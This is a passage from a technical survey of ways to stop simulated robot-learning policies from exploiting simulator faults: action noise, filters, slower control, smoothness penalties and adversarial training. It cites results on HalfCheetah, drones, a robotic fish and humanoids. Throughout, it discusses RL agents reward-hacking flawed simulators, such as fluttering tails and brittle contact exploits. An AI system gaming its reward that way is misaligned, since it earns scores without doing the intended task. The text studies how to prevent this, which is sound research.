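### Action noise on a simulated runner

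*SafeExplorer* reports a sweep of action noise on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward by running forwards. The learning method is a version of PPO that hands control to a separate recovery controller whenever the robot leaves a safe range of postures. The researchers retrained it at each noise level with ten random seeds. The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds:

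| Noise (standard deviation) | Reward | Change | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 ± 587 | −9% | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 ± 981 | −39% | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 ± 542 | −60% | 1,659 ± 1,807 |

The drop at 0.05 is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance, while the drop at 0.10 is about four times its standard error.

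Commands in the standard HalfCheetah run from −1 to 1. The earlier calculation assumed an exploit that needs ten exact actions and earns ten times the reward of honest play. Under those assumptions, noise of 0.05 is enough to defend against exploits with tolerance windows of up to about 0.06 either way, and noise of 0.10 is enough for windows of up to about 0.13. On this robot, doubling the noise to cover the wider windows would take away another third of the reward.

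That trade-off may not hold elsewhere, because the sweep covers one algorithm on one robot. The noise also disturbed the recovery controller, which could not adapt because its weights were fixed. The rewards are averages over the last tenth of training, with the noise still on. They therefore combine the lower achievable score with any failure to learn, and they do not measure caution.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a different combination, in which ordinary PPO was trained on HalfCheetah without noise and then tested with noise of 0.10 or 0.15. Action noise reduced performance less than observation noise at both levels, but the loss from action noise increased more from 0.10 to 0.15.

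### When noise stops the agent from learning

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained policies to balance a pole on a moving cart under several levels of noise, then tested each policy under several levels of noise. Policies trained without noise almost always did best, even in noisy tests. Action noise during training made little difference except at certain high levels, where the score collapsed. Observation noise during training cut the score to nearly zero.

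The policies trained without noise performed better under the same test noise, so most of this loss came from failed learning. When the noise was a random push on the pole, PPO's noise-trained policies got worse as training increased from 1 million to 2 million steps. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agent can't learn the behaviour of the cart and the noise at the same time.

Later work confirmed the damage from observation noise and found that some of it can be repaired. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated robots. Mild observation noise badly impaired a running quadruped and a walking humanoid, while action noise noticeably reduced performance only at higher levels. The two noise scales aren't directly comparable, because the robot's dynamics absorb part of the action noise.

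The paper then tried restarting the agent's networks from random weights every 200,000 steps. This improved the final scores on the two harder robots, and the overall advantage over plain SAC grew with the observation noise. Restarting doesn't change the task, so any score it recovers must have been lost to poor learning. With observation noise of 0.05, plain SAC's estimates of future reward on the quadruped grew out of control and never recovered. Restarts made no difference to the humanoid at that noise level.

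Training with noise can also reduce a real robot's performance. *REFINE-DP* (2026) fine-tuned a humanoid's motion planner with noise added to its readings to try to improve transfer. Noise of 1 centimetre reduced success on one real task from 70% to 25%, and 3 centimetres reduced it to 20%. The paper describes the resulting motion as chaotic, which suggests bad learning more than excessive caution.

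Very small noise seems to do little harm. Khraishi and Okhrati (2023), in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained three algorithms on five simulated robots with noise in the observations, rewards or episode lengths, then tested them without noise. They did not test action noise. One algorithm, TD3, improved by an average of 5.6% across the five robots when half of its readings had errors of up to 0.001. Observation noise with a standard deviation of 1 made TD3 fail however rarely they applied it.

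The largest gains are less convincing because they come from the best of roughly 90 noise settings for each algorithm and robot. For example, SAC's score on a humanoid rose from 4,072 to 5,464 with observation noise of 0.001, but the noise-free scores had a standard deviation of 1,913 over five seeds. If every setting were equally good and its scores varied that much, the best of 90 would beat the average by about 2,100 points by chance.

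### The Indoor-Training Effect

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) also found that agents trained without noise can do better in noisy tests, using tasks simple enough that they could look for a cause. The name comes from tennis, where someone who learns the strokes indoors may play better on a windy court than someone who learned in the wind.

They rebuilt PacMan, Pong and Breakout on grids small enough to list every possible state of the game. For each state and action, they calculated the probability of every next state and then altered it:

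new probability = (N × old probability + δ) / (N + sum of the δs)

Here N is the number of states and each δ is a random number with an average of zero, drawn before the game. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The noise gave previously impossible events, such as a ghost jumping across the board, a small chance of happening. It therefore changed how the game responded but not the action the agent chose. Combining two noise levels with different grids and different behaviour for the ghosts and the opposing paddle produced 60 versions of the games.

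Bono and colleagues compared agents trained and tested in the same noisy game with agents trained in the original game and tested in the noisy one. They trained 500 agents of each kind for 1,000 games, using two simple learning methods that store a value for each pair of state and action in a table. In versions of all three games, the agents trained without noise finished with higher average scores. The researchers report consistent results with DQN. The effect also appeared with more natural changes, such as a version described in MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, in which the ghosts moved normally but favoured up and down over left and right.

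The proposed explanation is that the result depends on what each agent practised. The researchers counted the state-action pairs that only one of the two kinds of agent had tried. When there were few, the agent trained without noise usually did as well or better, perhaps because the rules are easier to learn without interference. The noise-trained agent tended to do better when the two kinds had explored different parts of the game, presumably because the other had never practised some of the situations it met in the test.

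The evidence for this explanation is a modest rank correlation between the difference in exploration and the difference in score, 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. As the paper defines these differences, a positive correlation would contradict the explanation, so the researchers probably subtracted the scores in the opposite order from the one it states.

An agent that learned the noisy game perfectly would do at least as well in it as any other agent. The Indoor-Training Effect therefore comes from imperfect learning, and it might shrink with a better algorithm or more training. It is also a poor reason to leave noise out of a simulator that may contain brittle exploits, because Bono and colleagues didn't study exploits, and an agent that came to depend on one in noise-free training would probably do very badly once the noise began.

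### Caution that remains

Glossop and colleagues also measured a cost in noise-free conditions, though from domain randomisation. They trained PPO with different ranges of pole length, pole mass and cart mass, and measured the average error in balancing the pole (lower is better):

| Range of variation in training | Normal conditions | With observation and action noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 2.531 |
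| Low | 0.148 | 0.501 |
| Medium | 0.160 | 0.629 |
| High | 0.276 | 0.347 |

The widest range gave the best result under noise and the worst in normal conditions, as in the example of the robot beside the drop. The narrowest range made the policy much more robust with no apparent loss of performance in normal conditions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the usual explanation that training across very different conditions may produce a policy that favours actions that are safe in all of them, even on a robot that behaves exactly as expected.

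*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows this kind of caution in agents that trained without noise but earned a bonus for acting randomly. The agents gave up reward to avoid valuable states where many available actions lead to failure. The larger the bonus, the better their most likely actions withstood added noise. Action noise should have a similar effect, because it also makes a state dangerous when most nearby actions fail.

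The lasting loss in performance can also be small. In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025), networks trained with action noise were only slightly less accurate in noise-free tests than networks trained without it, although they took longer to reach that accuracy. Those networks learned a simple control task from a known target, so they had no reward to exploit. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the paper's method still completed the main task better than the alternatives when only the training was noisy, but it did notably worse at a secondary goal than when training and testing were both noisy or both noise-free.

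### Tasks that need precision

Noise can hurt performance most in fine assembly. In the earlier example, a ten-action exploit stops being worthwhile when each action has about a 79% chance of landing in its window. At that noise level, a legitimate task with one equally precise action would fail about one time in five, and a task with three would fail half the time. But if the three-action task tolerates twice as much error as the exploit, it succeeds 97% of the time. So noise can block the exploit and spare precise work only if the exploit needs tighter tolerances or more precise actions in total.

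Turning the noise off at deployment restores precision that the noise directly reduced, but it can't provide a skill that the policy never learned because noise spoiled most of its attempts. *InsertAnything* (2026) trains a robot to fit parts together with noise only in simulation. The simulator adds constant and changing errors to the readings, rescales the measured forces, and sometimes removes the force readings so that the policy has to manage with position and motion alone. On the real robot, the policy receives the actual measurements.

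A policy can stay precise more easily when variation is constant within each episode. *A General Peg-in-Hole Assembly Policy Based on Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports nearly 100% success across 8,192 randomised simulations within 100 rounds of training. However, brittle exploits also survive this kind of variation most easily.

The right amount of noise can differ between skills on the same robot. *SCDP* (2026) added action noise while collecting examples for a humanoid to imitate. When the examples included neither noise nor pushes, the humanoid recovered from disturbances in less than 33% of tests. Even a little noise raised this above 70%, but the highest noise level, 0.24, made the humanoid worse at recovering while standing still.

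### Reducing the cost

**Noise schedules.** Many researchers start with little noise and add more as the policy improves. Maloney and colleagues trained their robotic fish in ten stages, moving on whenever it reached more than 95% of its targets. The first stages added sensor noise and delay, the next varied the physics, and the last placed targets in harder directions. Starting with little noise makes sense because the SAC agents lost most of their ability to learn very early in training, and observation noise made the loss worse.

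The clearest comparison comes from language-model agents, which have no physics to exploit. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), agents trained with scheduled noise averaged 28.2 across four noise-free scores, compared with 26.4 for a fixed noise level and 24.1 for no noise. Agents trained with noise in every run averaged only 18.3. Keeping some training runs noise-free appears to have mattered more than the schedule.

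The evidence from robots is less direct. *REFINE-DP* got smoother arm movements by gradually widening the range of starting positions than by using the full range from the beginning, but this schedule varied positions, not noise. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) took two drone policies from the first stage of a staged training programme and tested them in a more detailed simulator. Neither completed the course, even though one had trained with injected noise.

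Scheduling the noise can also weaken the defence. If training starts without noise, the agent may learn an exploit first and have to abandon it as the noise grows, when its network may be less able to change. Reducing the noise during training is riskier still, because the exploit starts to yield more reward again. Switching the noise off after training avoids this problem because the policy no longer changes.

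Matching training noise to the hardware avoids losing performance to noise that the robot will never meet, but matched noise may be too weak to stop an exploit. Maloney and colleagues measured the errors of the fish's sensors and rounded them up, so that the policy never trained with less noise than it would meet in the pool. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* similarly advises engineers to measure a robot's behaviour as accurately as is practical before randomising what remains uncertain. The best direct evidence for matching is still the 1995 Khepera experiment, in which noise at the measured level worked better than no noise or twice as much, and doubled noise produced a robot that stalled when that noise was absent.

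In principle, a policy with memory can recover some of the performance lost to observation noise by combining several readings into one estimate. The fish's policy receives its three most recent camera frames, the age of each frame and its last three commands. On real robots, memory greatly improved the performance of OpenAI's block-turning hand but not that of the arm trained with random forces. A policy that can estimate more accurately from noisy readings can also use that estimate to carry out an exploit.

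## Filters, slower control and smoothness penalties compared with noise

Action noise disturbs legitimate movements as well as exploits. To stop an agent from acting faster than any real machine could, an engineer could instead forbid fast actuation and keep the simulator free of noise.

A hard limit on control speed works every time, whereas noise only makes an exploit less likely to succeed. If an exploit depends on shaking a joint 20 times a second and the policy can command at most 5 swings a second, the policy can't perform it, however large the reward or however often it tries. The engineer can also set the limit to match the real motors, without guessing the exploit's tolerance window. A limit can also stop speed exploits like the robotic fish's flutter, which noise may even favour.

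Simulated motors often need limits. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, blame many failed transfers to real robots on simulated motors that respond instantly and have no torque limit, so policies learn to rely on abrupt torque changes that real motors can't make.

Jerky control doesn't prove that a policy is exploiting anything. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a one-dimensional task with no noise and no complicated physics. Each agent saw its distance from a target, and the best action was to move by that distance. The agents still learned to make large moves back and forth around the target.

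### Filtering the commands

A low-pass filter lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. The simplest kind mixes each new command with the filter's last output:

filtered command = (1 − α) × last filtered command + α × new command

With α = 0.2, a command that alternates between +1 and −1 at every step shrinks to about ±0.11, while a constant command eventually passes through at full strength.

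The filter's memory causes trouble because the effect of a command depends on earlier commands that the policy may not see. When Mysore and colleagues added several filters to a trained policy on their simple task, two kinds caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third made the policy lose control completely. Training with a filter but without a record of past states could stop the agent from learning at all. Adding the record solved this on simple tasks but not on their drone. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* that a filter can also make the policy's raw commands oscillate more, although they call filters common and effective in robotics.

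### Why a filter was not enough for the fish

A policy can also push against a filter. The fish's simulated thrust grows with the square of the tail's speed. If the policy commands swings of size A at frequency f, and the tail follows the filtered command exactly, then

tail speed v = 2πfA / √(1 + (f/f_c)²)

where f_c is the filter's cutoff frequency. The filter shrinks faster swings, but v still rises with f, levelling off at 2πf_cA. With a 4 Hz cutoff, a 10 Hz command produces about 1.7 times the thrust of a 4 Hz command of the same size. The filter reduces the advantage of fluttering without ever reversing it. A steeper filter could reverse it. A cap on motor speed would not, because the policy could stay under it with smaller, faster swings.

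Maloney and colleagues therefore stopped the policy from commanding the motor directly and gave it a generator of rhythmic motion:

motor angle = centre + a₁ cos φ + b₁ sin φ + a₂ cos 2φ + b₂ sin 2φ

The policy chooses the centre, the four coefficients and how fast the phase φ advances, up to 4 cycles a second in training. The generator moves towards new settings gradually, with a time constant of a tenth of a second. The terms in 2φ can still exceed 4 Hz, but in simulation they evidently added little:

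| Control in simulation | Share of tail-velocity power below 4 Hz |
|---|---|
| Direct | 44% |
| Filtered, swimming forwards | 93% |
| Filtered, gait reversing | 68% |
| Generator | 97% |

The generator policy then worked on the real fish without further training, even though a scaling mistake had raised the frequency ceiling to 6 Hz. In an outdoor pool it came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 fixed targets, and of 5 of 8 when the researchers disturbed it, for example by prodding it with a stick. It missed all four targets that lay to the side and slightly behind, because it couldn't turn tightly enough.

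Maloney and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment, because they trained the three simulated policies with different models of the water and the motor. They also never tried the flutter on the real fish. The pool trials therefore show that a policy restricted to motions the simulator reproduces roughly correctly can transfer, but not that the restriction was necessary.

### Acting less often

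Having the policy act less often and hold each command for longer also rules out fast oscillation. At 10 commands a second, the policy can't command an oscillation faster than 5 Hz.

Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, tested this on a real Franka arm that had to reach given positions. They trained new policies in simulation at 10, 20, 50 and 100 commands a second, across a grid of 49 combinations of joint stiffness and damping. They counted a trial as a jitter failure if the standard deviation of any joint's velocity was above 0.04 radians per second in the last two seconds. This threshold separates the cases well, since the median was 0.001 when the arm settled and 0.675 when it shook.

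Jitter failures fell from 21.8% at 100 Hz to 5.0% at 10 Hz, with the sharpest drop between 50 and 20 Hz. Bronars and colleagues explain that at lower rates the joints have time to settle between commands, so the policy reacts less to brief readings unlike those in training.

This is good evidence about transfer but weak evidence about exploits. The shaking appeared when the policies ran on the real arm, and nothing suggests that they had been using a simulator fault to reach their targets. At the usual 50 Hz, varying the simulator's parameters by up to 10% during training did not stop the shaking, but the researchers did not test action noise as a remedy.

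Slower control delays the policy's reactions. A policy that acts ten times a second may take a tenth of a second to react to a slipping foot. A low control rate also leaves each command just as precise, so an exploit that needs one exact command can still work.

### Penalising changes between actions

Engineers can leave fast actions possible but make them expensive. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, give the two usual penalties on successive actions a:

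first-order penalty = ‖a(t) − a(t−1)‖

second-order penalty = ‖a(t) − 2a(t−1) + a(t−2)‖

Training subtracts a weighted first-order smoothness penalty, a second-order one, or both from the reward. The first-order penalty discourages any change in the command, while the second-order penalty discourages changes in the command's rate of change, so a command that changes at a steady rate incurs no second-order penalty.

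The choice between a first-order and a second-order penalty would matter for the fish. At 50 commands a second, a 30-degree swing once a second and a 3-degree swing ten times a second produce the same simulated thrust and have nearly the same first-order penalty. The second-order penalty is about nine times larger for the faster swing.

Chisari, Liniger and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality*, used a related method on a model car that drives at over 3 metres a second. Their policy chose how fast to change the steering and motor power, instead of setting them directly, and a penalty kept those changes small. They tried the penalty in two places:

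in the reward: r(t) − aᵀMa

in the policy's own training objective: score − m(s)ᵀM m(s)

where a is the action taken, m(s) is the policy's average action in state s, and M sets the cost of each kind of change. The reward version learned slowly. Chisari and colleagues explain that the agent has to work out whether a low reward came from a bad situation or from a jerky action. They left it out of their real-car results because it performed so badly.

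On the real track, the penalty in the training objective cut the average lap time from 13.5 to 11.4 seconds and the time outside the track limits from 2.2 to 1.1 seconds a lap. A conventional controller that planned ahead with a model of the car took 10.6 seconds a lap and spent 1.5 seconds outside the limits.

However, all of these learned policies also trained with noise. The simulator multiplied the car's accelerations by random factors, with ranges chosen to cover about 80% of the errors recorded on the real car. Without this randomisation the car could not complete a lap, so smooth control apparently could not replace it. Because the noise was proportional to acceleration, it was largest during abrupt manoeuvres and may itself have encouraged smoother driving.

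A large enough reward outweighs a weighted penalty, just as it outweighs an entropy bonus. Suppose an exploit needs ten abrupt changes and honest play needs none. If the exploit earns 100 points and honest play earns 10, the penalty must exceed 9 points per change for the exploit to score less than honest play. If the exploit earns 1,000 points, the penalty must exceed 99 points per change. The break-even noise for ten exact actions rose far less steeply with the reward.

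Panchal and colleagues replace penalty weights with limits. If the robot's joints or commands approach or exceed a limit, the episode may end, and the agent loses all later reward. They set tight limits for a humanoid's arms and looser ones for its legs, which have to react to uneven ground. In simulation, the arms' commands broke the rate limit in 0.12% of steps with this method, 0.18% with both weighted penalties and 6.2% with only the first-order penalty. The scores for following commanded speeds were 35.0, 36.0 and 39.0, respectively. An agent could still break a limit if an exploit's immediate reward outweighed the later reward it would lose.

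Some legitimate skills need abrupt actions. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), a large penalty on action changes improved imitation of most recorded motions but prevented the agent from learning a backflip.

### Penalising sharp responses

Mysore and colleagues' method, CAPS, penalises strong reactions to tiny differences in the readings, along with changes over time:

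objective = J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s_t + e)‖

Here π(s) is the action the policy chooses in state s, e is a small random error, and the λs are weights. The temporal penalty compares actions in consecutive states, and the spatial penalty compares the action in a state with the action in a slightly altered copy of that state.

The spatial penalty is closely related to observation noise. If the difference is squared and e has variance σ² in each reading, the average penalty for small errors is

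σ² × Σ (∂π/∂s)²

which has the same form as the slope penalty that Bishop derived for networks trained on noisy inputs. But the simulator never feeds the altered reading to the robot. Observation noise makes a strong response costly only where the resulting error reduces the reward, while CAPS makes it costly everywhere, including where a quick reaction prevents a fall.

Mysore and colleagues flew drones with each penalty alone and with both. They compared them with the best policy from Neuroflight, an earlier project that had tried to get smooth control by designing the reward carefully:

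| Policy on the real drone | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| Temporal penalty | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Spatial penalty | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| Both penalties | 9.3 | 4.9 |

CAPS reduced the current by nearly 80%, and every policy trained with it was fit to fly, compared with only a handful of Neuroflight's. The Neuroflight policy wasted power through jerky control, but it followed the pilot's commands more accurately on the real drone than any of the smoother policies did, so its accuracy did not depend on an error in the simulator.

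Later methods limit the policy's Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest K for which

‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ ≤ K ‖s₁ − s₂‖

for every pair of states. In practice, Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, use a penalty that encourages a small slope without guaranteeing a limit:

objective = J − λ × average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

where π(a|s) is now the probability density of action a in state s. For a single normally distributed action with mean μ(s) and a fixed standard deviation σ, the average works out as

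(1/σ²) × ‖∂μ/∂s‖²

The penalty therefore grows when the policy responds more steeply or reduces its exploration noise. Halving the spread of that noise quadruples the penalty, which should discourage an agent from becoming precise.

Chen and colleagues compared four ways of training a simulated humanoid to walk, with three random seeds each. Jitter here is the third derivative of the commands:

| Method | Jitter | Task score |
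|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.2 | 28.9 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.9 | 25.0 |
| Smoothness penalties in the reward | 5.7 | 26.6 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 3.2 | 26.0 |
| Lipschitz penalty, five times stronger | 0.2 | 16.1 |

The strongest penalty made the robot sluggish. The smaller losses are harder to interpret, because the unsmoothed policy may have scored higher by using movements that only an ideal motor could make. Chen and colleagues didn't report testing that policy on a real robot. Policies with the moderate Lipschitz penalty walked on several real humanoids, but the researchers didn't test running or jumping.

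Recent papers propose ways to reduce the loss of performance. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, replace the single limit with one that depends on direction, so a robot can be soft in one direction and firm in another. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drop the spatial penalty. They prove that the temporal penalty also limits how much actions differ between states that lead to the same next state, and report that it preserves performance better.

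### Which exploits survive

A filter, a low control rate or a smoothness penalty would not stop the invented arm from exploiting the faulty block. The arm can bring its fingertip to the block's edge slowly, with the wrist at exactly the right angle, and still collect 50 points. Its commands are smooth and it needs no sharp reactions. Enough action noise would stop the exploit. The fish's flutter is still worthwhile under noise, but a frequency limit rules it out. Neither noise nor these limits on control would stop a slow exploit with a wide tolerance window, such as shoving a block across a table with too little friction.

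| Method | Exploits it should stop | Honest skills it can block | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise | Those that need exact actions | Fine assembly | Large prizes, cheap retries, wide windows |
| Low-pass filter | Those that need fast oscillation | Quick recovery | The policy pushes harder, or can't learn without a memory |
| Slower control | Those that need rapid corrections | Fast reactions | One exact command is enough |
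| Penalty on action changes | Those that need many abrupt changes | Backflips and other sudden movements | A large prize outweighs it |
| Penalty on sharp responses | Those that need strong reactions to small differences | Fast, accurate tracking | A smooth memorised movement avoids it |

Using noise and smoothing together would cover more exploits, but the order matters, because a filter placed after the noise removes much of it. A soft, heavily damped joint does the same. Bronars and colleagues show that if a joint has stiffness K_p and damping K_d, continuous white noise of strength σ² in its target position gives the joint a position variance of

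σ² K_p / (2K_d)

Suppose such a joint takes about a tenth of a second to respond (K_d/K_p = 0.1) and the simulator redraws the noise every 20 milliseconds. The standard deviation of the joint's position error is then about a third of that of the command noise. An exploit that needs an exact joint angle would still work with about three times as much command noise as it would if the joint followed commands perfectly.

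### The missing comparison

The benchmark by Christmann and colleagues comes closest to comparing smoothness methods with noise. They tested seven methods on eight simulated tasks, with nine random seeds each. Some scores fell sharply. CAPS reduced the score for landing a simulated spacecraft from 170 to −117, and a method that rescales the network's last layer reduced a robot hand's score for turning a cube from 5,025 to 166.

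They then ran policies for three of the tasks on a real four-legged robot. This time they added randomisation to the training, in the form of action noise, sensor noise, and variation in mass, friction and motor gains. For two of the tasks, they also ran an ordinary policy trained without randomisation. Randomisation alone made the real robot's control significantly smoother, and the smoothness methods helped less than they had in simulation. In two of the three tasks, several of these methods produced less smooth control than an ordinary policy trained with randomisation. Noise may account for part of randomisation's effect, but the researchers didn't test it separately from the variation in the robot's physical properties.

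*DAMPER* (2026) compares its own method with five other smoothness methods and with unsmoothed agents on six tasks, but none of its baselines was trained with noise. Nobody seems to have trained policies with noise, with filters and with smoothness penalties in the same flawed simulator and then checked which of the simulator's faults each policy exploits. Existing benchmarks measure task scores and smoothness, and a policy can do well on both while relying on a slow, precise exploit.

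## Training against an adversary that chooses the disturbance

A brittle exploit can still succeed by luck under random noise. Researchers can remove that chance by training a second agent, the adversary, to pick the disturbance that lowers the first agent's score the most. A limit on the size of the disturbance keeps the task possible.

### From the average to the worst case

With action noise, training maximises the agent's average score over random errors. With an adversary, it maximises the lowest score that any allowed errors could produce:

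max over policies π of [ min over errors e of J(π, e) ], with |eₜ| ≤ d at every step

where e is the whole series of errors added to the agent's commands and d is the largest error the adversary may add.

Suppose an exploit works only if one action lands within w of a target, and the agent's aim is off by x. An adversary that sees the command before disturbing it can push the action d further from the target. The total error is then |x| + d, so if d is larger than w, the exploit fails however well the agent aims, however often it retries and however large the reward is. Normally distributed noise is much weaker against a single-action exploit, since its standard deviation had to reach 8w even when the exploit was worth only ten times as much as honest play.

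The invented arm's shot tolerates an error of 0.002 radians and its ordinary push tolerates 0.1, so any limit on the adversary between those values removes the shot and leaves the push intact. With a limit of 0.005, the shot earns nothing, whereas normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 left it worth 15.5 points on average. A limit of d also makes any honest task that tolerates less than d impossible.

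All this assumes that the adversary sees the command first. If both sides choose at the same moment, the agent can gamble. With d = 1.5w, the adversary's best plan is to push fully left or fully right at random, and the agent can guess the direction and aim to cancel the push. Its chances of completing the exploit are then:

| Exact actions needed | Uniform random noise up to 1.5w | Adversary that chooses at the same moment | Adversary that sees the command |
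|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0% |

If one exact action is worth ten times as much as honest play, an adversary that can't see the command needs a disturbance limit of about 10w, the same as uniform noise. In practice, adversaries usually see the robot's state but not the command. Seeing the state is enough if the agent always does the same thing in the same state, because the adversary can learn to predict the command.

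An adversary's advantage over random noise also grows with the number of things it can disturb. Suppose a robot has 111 sensor readings, and the largest allowed error in any one of them shifts a joint command by an amount c. An adversary that gives every error the harmful sign shifts the command by 111c. Random errors drawn uniformly from the same range mostly cancel out, and typically shift the command by about 6c. The adversary is therefore about 18 times as effective as noise. With only 11 readings, it is about 6 times as effective.

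Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, compared the two on simulated robots. They trained policies with ordinary PPO, then disturbed the readings either at random or with a trained adversary, under the same limit:

| Robot | Readings | Limit on each error | No disturbance | Random errors | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
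| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |

Random errors hardly affected Ant, which has by far the most readings, but the adversary made it move backwards. The last column gives the result for the strongest of several adversaries for each robot, which exaggerates the contrast a little. Still, a policy can evidently look robust under random noise and fail completely under errors no larger than the noise.

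### A second agent that pushes the robot

The best-known method applies forces to the simulated robot instead of adding errors to its commands or readings. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that a mistake in a simulator acts like a missing force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, an extra force opposes the real robot's motion. A policy that can cope with any force up to some limit should therefore cope with many modelling mistakes, including ones that nobody has listed. The idea comes from H∞ control, a branch of engineering that treats disturbances as if an opponent chose them.

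At each step both agents see the robot's state and act. The robot's agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the objective is

max over μ of [ min over ν of E( r₀ + r₁ + … ) ]

where μ is the agent's policy and ν is the adversary's. Training alternates between them. First the agent learns for some rounds while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary learns while the agent stays fixed, and the cycle repeats until the policies settle.

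Pinto and colleagues chose where the adversary could push each robot. On HalfCheetah it pushed the torso and both feet, and on the one-legged Hopper only the foot. They trained 50 policies for each task. In tests without any disturbance, the best HalfCheetah policy trained with an adversary scored 5,444, compared with 5,093 for the best one trained normally. For Walker2d, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418. The other three robots did about equally well with both methods. The policies trained with an adversary also kept more of their score when the robot's mass or the floor's friction changed.

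An adversary's forces could in principle stop some exploits that aren't brittle, which random noise can't do. If the block on the table weighs half a kilogram and its friction coefficient is 0.05 when it should be 0.5, the simulator leaves out about 2.2 newtons of friction. An adversary that can push the block with 2.2 newtons does the most damage by opposing its motion, which replaces the missing friction. The match is imperfect, since real friction doesn't push a block backwards once it has stopped. Pinto and colleagues' friction tests lend the idea some support, although an ordinary policy could also fail on a different floor because it had never practised there.

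A spurious contact force is harder for an adversary to oppose. The force that shoots the invented arm's block across the table is enormous, and an adversary strong enough to cancel it would also prevent the arm from doing anything else. The adversary would have to disturb the placement of the fingertip instead, as an error in the command does.

The adversary can also be a whole robot. *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) puts two arms in one workspace, where the right arm has to pick up a block and the left arm tries to prevent it. The right arm succeeded about 50% of the time after adversarial training and about 30% after ordinary training. When the left arm moved at random, the two training methods did about equally well. The adversarially trained arm sometimes pushed its opponent's gripper out of the way to reach the block, a skill that has little use in other settings.

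### An adversary that changes the commands

Action-robust training is closer to action noise. Tessler and colleagues give the adversary control over the command in one of two ways:

replacing: executed action = adversary's action with probability α, otherwise the agent's action

mixing: executed action = (1 − α) × agent's action + α × adversary's action

They compare replacement to a sudden shove and mixing to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also uses replacement, and seeks the policy that scores best when the adversary takes over this way.

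The two versions protect against different exploits. Under replacement with α = 0.1, an exploit that needs one action still works 90% of the time, and one that needs ten works 35% of the time. If the exploit earns ten times the reward of the intended behaviour, its expected reward falls below that of the intended behaviour only when it needs 22 or more uninterrupted actions. The width of the tolerance window hardly matters, because the substitute action can be anywhere in the robot's range.

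With mixing, whether an exploit survives depends on the width of its window. If commands run from −1 to 1, an α of 0.1 lets the adversary move every command by up to 0.1 either way. An agent whose commands are predictable can't use an exploit with a narrower window, even if the exploit takes only one action. An agent that randomises its commands can sometimes succeed by chance, as in the earlier table. Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy under mixing may have to be random, whereas under replacement some deterministic policy is always optimal.

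They tried values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 on Hopper, with five training runs each, and tested the policies without an adversary on robots of different masses. Replacement worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. Mixing was often competitive, but small changes to the settings could change its results drastically. On most of the other robots, both methods beat DDPG, the ordinary algorithm they were based on, even when nothing disturbed the robot.

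That gain didn't always come from practice under disturbance. In one experiment, the adversary affected only the learning calculations and never the robot's movements during training. Mixing still kept most of its advantage, so it apparently works partly by steadying the learning. A better score from mixing is therefore weak evidence that the adversary made some fragile behaviour fail. Replacement needed the adversary to affect both the calculations and the movements.

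### An adversary that alters the readings

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, study an adversary that changes only what the agent observes. In state s, the adversary shows the agent another state ν(s) from a set B(s) of allowed alternatives, usually those in which each reading is off by no more than ε. The agent acts on the false state, but the next state and the reward depend on the true one.

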